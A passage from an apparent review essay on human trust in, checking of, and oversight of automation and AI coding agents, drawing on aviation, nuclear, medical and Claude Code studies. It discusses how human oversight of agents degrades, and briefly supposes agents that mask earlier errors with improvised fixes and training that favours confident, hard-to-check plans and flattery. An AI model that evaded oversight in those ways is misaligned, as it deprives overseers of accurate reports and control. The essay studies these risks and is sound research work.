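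Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems, so somebody who trusts all software about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment. An administrator has specific trust if she lets the agent compile the list of accounts but not decide which ones are inactive, or if she trusts it less in the week after her company changes its login system.

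People base their trust in automation on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Ninety-nine correct lists are evidence about performance. If the administrator also knows that the agent reads only the main login table, and so misses people who log in by phone, she has evidence about process and can tell which lists to doubt. Few users can examine how a language model reaches its answers, so they probably rely heavily on performance, which in practice means the errors they have noticed.

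### When is a check worth making?

Calibrated trust gives a user a good idea of how likely an error is, but that doesn't settle whether to check. A check costs the same whether or not it finds anything. It pays off only if there is an error and the check finds it. So a user should check if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that a check would find it, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking.

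Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its jobs, and a one-minute check finds half of them. On average, the check saves 1% of the time a mistake would take to fix. That is 0.6 minutes if the fix would take 60 minutes and six minutes if it would take 600, so the check is worth doing only when the fix would take more than 100 minutes. The administrator could therefore be right to check the agent's deletions but not its folder names, even while trusting it equally in both jobs. A rule like this is one way to set the standard of checking that Moray and Inagaki asked for.

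The rule is a simplification. It compares averages, so someone who couldn't survive a rare disaster should check more than it recommends. It also ignores what users learn by checking, and a user who never checks will not find out that p has gone up.

The value of p should be the one for the particular job. Suppose 90 of an agent's next 100 jobs are routine and never go wrong, while the other ten are unusual and go wrong one time in five. The average error rate is still 2%. If each error loses 60 minutes, a user who knows only the average would check nothing. Resolution and specificity are useful in practice because they let a user spot the unusual jobs, spend ten minutes checking those ten, and save 60 minutes on average.

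Poor skill lowers d. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks to do with a coding agent. (Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in 1997, is a co-author.) The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

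Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. If we use them as values of d in the example above, an advanced programmer should check whenever a mistake would waste more than about 88 minutes, but a beginner only when it would waste more than about 300. Beginners have less reason to check because they are less likely to find the error, but they are still at risk from it, so they would do better to ask a colleague to check or to keep the job small enough to understand. Real checks also take longer than a minute. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't.

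Low skill can also distort a user's estimate of p. If an agent fails once in 50 jobs and a user finds a sixth of its errors, the user will see about one failure in 300 jobs and think the agent much better than it is, unless other people report the errors the user missed. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but participants' confidence was consistent with it. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

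In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Often it was too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A person has to suspect a problem with refunds to think of that test. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

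### Can people tell good output from bad?

The judgement that the rule requires of users is usually called *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, uses a two-part definition: people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect, and they act on the difference. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. Researchers need to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

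Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both in an experiment with 400 online workers. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from the model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time on the logic questions, and tried three ways of making people more careful. The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

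| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Arguing for an answer without stating it | 58% | 63% |

People who saw ordinary advice could barely tell good from bad, following it 66% of the time when it was good and 56% of the time when it was bad. Highlighting and withholding the answer seem to have made people warier of all advice. Only the reminder reliably made them better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. That is a little surprising, since the word "Verify" had so little effect in Skitka's flight simulator. But each person saw just four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues expect users would learn to ignore a daily reminder.

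On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about the advice than after they made the right one, so a rise in confidence did not indicate good judgment.

In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 participants solved puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and they could choose whether to consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They followed far more advice than Bo's participants,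 perhaps because they didn't have to give their own answer first, but the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice was about as small.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but the term makes it sound worse than it necessarily is. With those gains and losses, the chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. By the checking rule, people also had little reason to scrutinise an answer when mistakes carried no penalty. In a later experiment with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. So people do check more when they have a reason to. The bonus made finding an error more valuable and the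 feedback showed that the chatbot made errors, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Programmers judging code have similar trouble. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by a language model, which are lines of code stating conditions that should hold when the program runs. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance, and they were similarly confident about both. Explanations in plain English did not help overall.

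Better interfaces may make checking faster before they make it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and became more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In terms of the rule, the display lowered c but did not change d. More checks therefore become worth making, though the extra confidence was unearned.

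All these experiments contained many more errors than a good current model makes on similar tasks, so they are evidence of how well people tell correct output from incorrect when both are common. The aviation experiments suggest that people will check less when errors are rare.

### Disposition, fluent language and failures

Some people are more inclined than others to trust a system before they have used it. Researchers call this dispositional trust, as distinct from trust that depends on the situation or is learned from experience. Lee and See report, from studies of trust between people, that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. Dizon and colleagues suspected that dispositional trust explained the large differences between their students.

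A trusting disposition doesn't seem to make people gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of potential for complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but this needs more research. By contrast, PsyPost reports that people with more trust in AI were more likely to surrender to it in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The two results may not conflict, because a general readiness to trust differs from trust in AI.

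How an answer sounds also affects how much people believe it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites a study by Steyvers and others, which found that the style and length of an explanation influence users' confidence regardless of the answer's quality. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated the combined risk by multiplying how often a model was overconfident by how often people relied on confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, averaged across languages, and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, and the figures depend as much on the models' errors as on how readily people believe them. Still, fluent writing is weak evidence of good performance, because these models also write fluently when they are wrong.

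People also tend to trust a conclusion they already accept. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's verdict was the strongest influence on trust, even when the model's reasoning was flawed. Participants missed the error and showed high reliance in 27.5% of trials when the flaw was a missing step, compared with 14.5% when it was a contradiction. A missing step is harder to notice because it leaves nothing on the page to object to.

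Failures can lower trust, but many users seem to trust software as much after a failure as before. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, had affected their trust. Trust had not changed for 49%, while 20% reported a small fall and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who already expected a few errors has no reason to change their opinion after seeing one. Some participants also said their trust varied with the task. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about, which is a sound policy given how low skill affects d.

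The vigilance that follows a failure may not last. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed silent defects 12 times out of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only once out of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some defects were much harder than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It also fits poorly with Bahner's spacecraft experiment, where students who experienced failures in training stayed vigilant afterwards. Perhaps people need to see several failures before their vigilance lasts.

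After seeing their results at the halfway point, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first round. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may have contributed to the improvement. Their confidence stayed almost as high and indicated no more reliably than before whether they had succeeded.

### Do experienced users supervise agents better?

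A half-hour laboratory study may reveal little about people who have used an agent for months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions, drawn from whole Claude Code sessions and from individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from thousands of API customers. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records themselves.

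Newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. This rise reflects what the most ambitious users were doing rather than ordinary practice.

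Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company thinks experienced users may interrupt more often because they are actively monitoring the agent and have a better sense of when to intervene. This is plausible, and if it is right, experience brings trust closer to what the agent deserves.

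Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%). An agent that stops when it is unsure gives the user some information about p, because she can relax a little when it continues. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent won't stop if it is wrong without being unsure.

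The rise in interruptions has more ordinary explanations. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions rise even if she objects as often as before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a mistake. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

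Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company presents this as encouraging too, and it may be. But if more interruptions and fewer interventions can both be good signs, the counts alone can't show whether anyone is supervising well.

Anthropic's data don't include the error rate, so they can't show whether experienced users supervise better than new users. Suppose 40 turns in every 1,000 go wrong. New users interrupt 50 turns, including 15 of the bad ones, and experienced users interrupt 90. If those 90 include 30 of the bad turns, the experienced users are better supervisors. If they still include only 15, the experienced users have interrupted 40 more good turns without catching any more bad ones.

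The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Few people use any product that much. Users who got poor results may have left, as with the long-standing users in the Economic Index.

In an experiment closer to this question, Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that people who often delegated work to AI were better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. People with more Python skill were better at it. With 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of experience with agents.

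Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that knowledge of the subject matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that had run into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

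These comparisons control for the type and estimated value of the work, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. A successful session also doesn't show that the user caught errors. Still, both studies suggest that knowing the subject helps users oversee the agent more than hours spent with it.

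To answer this question, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first sessions and find out which of the agent's jobs contained errors, including errors discovered weeks later. They could then track how many errors each person caught in time, and how much good work they interrupted, as they gained experience. Because serious errors are rare, the researchers might, with users' consent, plant harmless ones at random in users' own projects. If they also asked users before each check how likely an error was, they could see whether trust was becoming better calibrated or only increasing.

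Repeating the February study would be less informative now, because Anthropic has turned approval prompts off by default on most individual and team plans. A session without manual approvals may mean only that the user didn't change the settings.

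## Do experienced people stay able to take over?

When an agent stops halfway or goes wrong, a person may have to finish the job. In laboratory experiments, people who were watching automation often do this worse than people who were more involved in the work, apparently because they have lost track of the situation. There is less evidence that experienced people also lose the underlying skill. That evidence suggests that remembering, planning and diagnosing decline more than manual skills, and very little of it comes from people who use AI agents.

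### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how automation can make an operator's job harder. It is mainly about process plants, where a computer handles normal running and a person takes over in abnormal conditions. Designers leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including handling many emergencies. This requires practice at controlling the plant, knowledge of how it behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Operators get all three from running the plant by hand every day, and automation takes that work away.

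Physical skills deteriorate without use, so Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Experienced operators who are in practice can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. An operator who has lost this skill also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

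Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge asked readers to consider a school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of what a process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they might come in a quarter or half an hour before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time.

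Automation takes away operators' practice at a job that now demands more skill. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual treatment. Bainbridge argued that the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average.

Having the operator watch the computer doesn't solve the problem. Companies install the computer because it does the job better than a person, so the operator can't check every decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating until it no longer can. Similarly, an agent could get past three errors with improvised fixes and stop at the fourth. The administrator who takes over would see the fourth error but might not know about the earlier fixes.

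Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Her paper is short and reasons mostly from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, with few measurements of operators who had lost either. It is also about people who have to act fast. She noted that if shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically, and that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lot of office work is like this. The administrator can stop the agent and spend the morning reading its log, whereas a pilot can't stop the aircraft. But some office jobs cause problems if they stop partway. If the agent fails halfway through moving four hundred accounts to a new system, some staff may be unable to log in to either system, and the administrator has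 to act quickly.

Bainbridge's argument covers two losses: people lose track of what the system has been doing, and they lose the skill to do the work themselves. These losses differ in how fast they happen and how people recover from them. An administrator back from a week's holiday still knows how to restore an account. She doesn't know what the agent did that morning, but she can find out by reading the log. If she hasn't restored an account for two years, she may read the whole log and still not know what to do.

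### Losing track of the situation

Someone who has been watching automation instead of doing the task may take over slowly or poorly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually attribute it to poor *situation awareness*, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. It includes noticing the relevant facts and understanding what they mean.

Endsley and Kiris tested this explanation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI, which then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. They concluded that this loss was most likely caused by a shift from actively working through information to passively taking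 it in.

Participants had no other task to distract them. In the experiments on complacency, people who only had to watch the automation noticed its failures efficiently. Apparently, people can pay enough attention to notice that automation has failed without understanding the situation well enough to take over quickly.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The degree of automation was higher if the system did more of a given stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The table shows average rank correlations. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no pattern.

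| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation was associated with better performance while it worked and worse performance once it stopped. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

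The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also recommended or carried out an action. The correlation with performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. For the administrator, the first kind would be an agent that shows her when each account was last used, and the second would be one that recommends which accounts to delete. People who still choose the action themselves may have to understand the situation to do so, and so be better prepared when the automation stops.

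The −0.90 correlation is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people managed after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group. Rank correlations also give the direction of an effect but not its size. An experiment in which people were two seconds late in taking over could count as much as one in which they lost control altogether, as long as both differences were statistically significant.

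Results also varied a good deal between experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) studied intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. The meta-analysis classifies this experiment as one where situation awareness rose with automation and performance after a breakdown hardly changed.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

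In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who had just learned the task. Only four experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found little sign of the lumberjack effect in these four. They objected that experiments on newly trained students can't predict what experts do in complex workplaces.

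That is weak evidence against the effect, since only one of the four studies measured performance after a breakdown. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no difference between degrees of automation. The objection does show how little researchers had tested the effect on experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight crews of licensed operators in a full nuclear-plant simulator. The crews worked through procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and during each scenario a pressure relief valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of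 Automation Modelling*, had already listed a series of simulator studies of automation going back to 1997 and described their "road to disillusionment".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect, mainly because the valve had failed, not the computer support. If an assistant built to help with faults keeps working, more help from it may well improve how people handle a fault.

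They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance either, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

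The objection about the valve is a good one, but it doesn't refute the result, because the stuck valve also stopped the automation from continuing with the procedure, so the crews lost some of its help. Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or performance. They also argued that the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation.

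Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Suppose a server breaks down and an agent guides the administrator through the repair. A more capable agent will probably help her, because it still works and leaves her more time to think. But if the agent gives her wrong instructions or stops responding, she has to manage without the help she was relying on. The nuclear experiment was closer to the case where the server fails, and the lumberjack effect is about the case where the agent fails.

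Automation can let a person's attention drift, but it can also free it for other tasks. Bainbridge described a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies. According to Bainbridge, Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things. The nuclear crews may have benefited in the same way.

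The out-of-the-loop problem is therefore fairly well established for novices doing simple tasks, but its size among experts is uncertain. Wickens and colleagues note that the same problems often appear in aviation accident reports, so experts can have them too. But those reports leave out the flights on which a crew took over smoothly, so they can't show how often experts fail. Office workers who use agents are somewhere between the two groups in the experiments. They may know their own systems as well as the nuclear operators did, but few have a trained crew beside them or rehearse what to do when the agent fails.

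### Which skills pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for a decline in skill itself, which is the slower loss. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of its automation.

A flight director shows pilots which control movements to make, and an autopilot can make the movements for them. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along its route. All 16 pilots had learned to fly without these systems. At the time of the study, 11 of them still practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off, but only two did so with the flight director off as well. None kept up the older way of navigating, in which the pilot tunes in to radio beacons and works out the aircraft's position.

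To test control skills, Casner and colleagues had the pilots follow a route that was already in the flight management computer. The table shows how often the pilots strayed from it while arriving at an airport.

| Errors on arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
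| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Pilots who reported little recent practice did not do reliably worse either, and Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and handling the controls had held up reasonably well. They did see some decline. In the busy few minutes when pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions and 6% in the other. With only 16 pilots, the experiment could have missed a real decline. The altitude errors in the table rose from one to five, and a larger study might have found that this was more than chance.

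The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. Separately, the researchers introduced instrument faults with the usual warnings turned off. The pilots made more frequent and more serious errors in keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising the faults.

The pilots kept some navigation skills. All but one could still tune in to a beacon, and all but one reached it. But they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew the computer's route by hand on arrival, their altitude errors had averaged under 1,000 feet. The larger errors seem to come more from losing track of which altitude came next than from clumsy handling.

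These results only partly fit Bainbridge's account. She expected the fine timing of physical control to decline without practice, but these pilots mostly kept it. The results better support her concern about losing knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the situation. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

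Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to use automation, so the study can't show how much skill each of them had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating by beacon. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills were surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had not flown at all in the meantime, so the 1971 study doesn't show what people forget while they supervise automation.

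Supervision may preserve some skill if the supervisor keeps thinking about the task. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by hand without it. How well pilots did on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while they were using automation. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills better. But the study can't rule out the reverse, that pilots with weaker skills let their minds wander because they find the automation harder to follow.

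The results for control skills give little reassurance about office work, where little of the skill is manual. The administrator will probably remember how to click through a list of accounts, but she is more likely to forget which systems depend on an account or in what order to restore them.

### When doctors and accountants lose the software

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies at four centres in Poland before and after they introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. It examined how well experienced doctors did without the software once they were used to it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

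In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, though its true size could plausibly be from about two to ten points. Once the software had arrived, whether doctors used it depended on the date of the examination, so they couldn't simply have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

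The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The patients may have been different, and the doctors were busier, since the total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Software of this kind usually helps doctors find more adenomas, but the detection rate with it switched on was 25.3%, lower than before it arrived. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than the software could make up for, or something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

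If the software was responsible, the doctors may have changed a habit rather than lost a skill. A doctor used to the software marking suspicious spots may search the image less actively without it. This habit could form within three months and might disappear after a few weeks of working unaided. Losing the ability to recognise an adenoma would be more serious. The detection rates don't show which of these happened.

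*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the closest case from office software, an accounting firm that had relied on a system to automate its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the system, its accountants found that they no longer had the skills to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

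Nobody had a reason to test the accountants, because the accounts still came out right. Similarly, an administrator whose agent works well may not discover that she has forgotten how to restore an account until she has to do it herself.

The researchers studied only one firm, and they did so after the fact. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the system arrived, and those who joined later may never have learned to do the work by hand. The case shows that an office can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often this happens or how long it takes.

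### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Companies and regulators rely on people to catch agents' mistakes, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and subject knowledge this requires.

An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a plan with many steps and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces more than she can read, so she starts to approve actions without checking them. She also practises the work less, which makes her a worse judge of it. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of the agent on them.

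The table compares the evidence for these steps, including some that other sources supply.

| Step in the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop checking closely | Anthropic's test of approval prompts; interviews with developers | Flight and process-control simulators |
| They lose track of the work | Developers' own accounts | Navigation and control experiments, with a conflicting result from nuclear crews |
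| They lose the skill to judge or redo it | No before-and-after measurements | Pilots, doctors and accountants |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None; Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" | Studies of flattery by chatbots |

The evidence about agents is strongest for the first step. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, especially late in a session. But a decline within one session is more likely to come from habit or fatigue than from loss of skill, and rest might reverse it.

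For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues draw on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers described becoming distant from the code they had to review. They also cite people who complain that supervising coding agents is tedious. These accounts are believable and match what Endsley and Kiris found in their navigation task. But the developers were describing their own experience, and nobody tested how well they could take over.

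The third step relies on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss from other kinds of automation, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. They describe that evidence as initial. Brain activity while writing an essay also can't show whether an experienced programmer will be worse at finding a bug a year later.

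Programmers differ from pilots in ways that could make skill loss either less or more severe. An airline pilot supervises much the same task on every flight, whereas a programmer may give an agent one job and do the next by hand, which keeps some skills in use. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also planned tasks carefully before the agent started, so they still practised planning. They might get worse at writing code while staying good at deciding what to build. But airlines test their pilots regularly, and most offices have no equivalent check on whether staff can still work without an agent.

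The slogan is also stronger than the evidence for it. Casner's results suggest that people who keep thinking about the task while automation performs it may keep much of their mental skill. If so, the harm comes from inattentive oversight and lack of practice rather than from oversight itself. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want designers to build agents that keep overseers thinking.

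They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people are failing to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which might be a sign of adaptation, though nobody knows whether they catch more errors.

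The last step is the most speculative. Suppose a tired administrator approves any plan that is short and sounds confident, but reads the long ones that list their risks. If a developer counts her approvals as successes, training will favour short, confident plans, which are harder to check, even if no one at the company intends this. Research on flattery makes this plausible, because it finds that users prefer chatbots that agree with them and trust them more. The developer could correct for some of the bias by also checking whether the approved plans worked.

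## Do learners acquire less skill when software does the work?

Deskilling affects people who once knew how to do the work. A newcomer who has an agent from the first day may never learn to do it, which is called impaired skill formation. In several randomised experiments, learners did worse on a later test without AI if AI had done the work they were meant to learn from. Other learners who used AI did as well as or better than people without it, often because they asked it for explanations or gave it a part of the job that the test didn't cover. Most of these tests took place within a week, so the effect on skill over a year is unclear.

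### What doing a task teaches

Suppose the administrator leaves, and her successor has to restore a colleague's deleted account. If he does it by hand, he has to remember the steps or work them out. He tries to restore the mailbox first and gets an error, because a mailbox must belong to an account. He finds out why, restores the account and then the mailbox, and will probably get the order right next time.

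Learners who do the work themselves learn both from producing it and from their errors. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) summarises research showing that people often remember material longer when they have to produce or recall it themselves than when conditions maximise their immediate performance. An error also corrects a false belief, and to fix the error learners have to work out how the parts of the system depend on each other.

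If he asks an agent to restore the account, the agent works out the steps and fixes the error, perhaps without mentioning it. He still decides what he wants and checks that his colleague can log in. He can learn something from the log, but he doesn't practice recalling the steps or recovering from a mistake.

Some effort teaches very little. Cognitive load theory, an account of how people learn with a limited working memory, distinguishes the effort of understanding the material from effort caused by poor presentation. If the successor spends half an hour searching a badly organised manual, he mostly learns his way around the manual. Software that finds the right page for him saves time with little loss of skill. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, warns about AI use that bypasses the struggle that builds skill. By this reasoning,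 the harm should depend on which kind of effort the software removes.

### Learning a programming library

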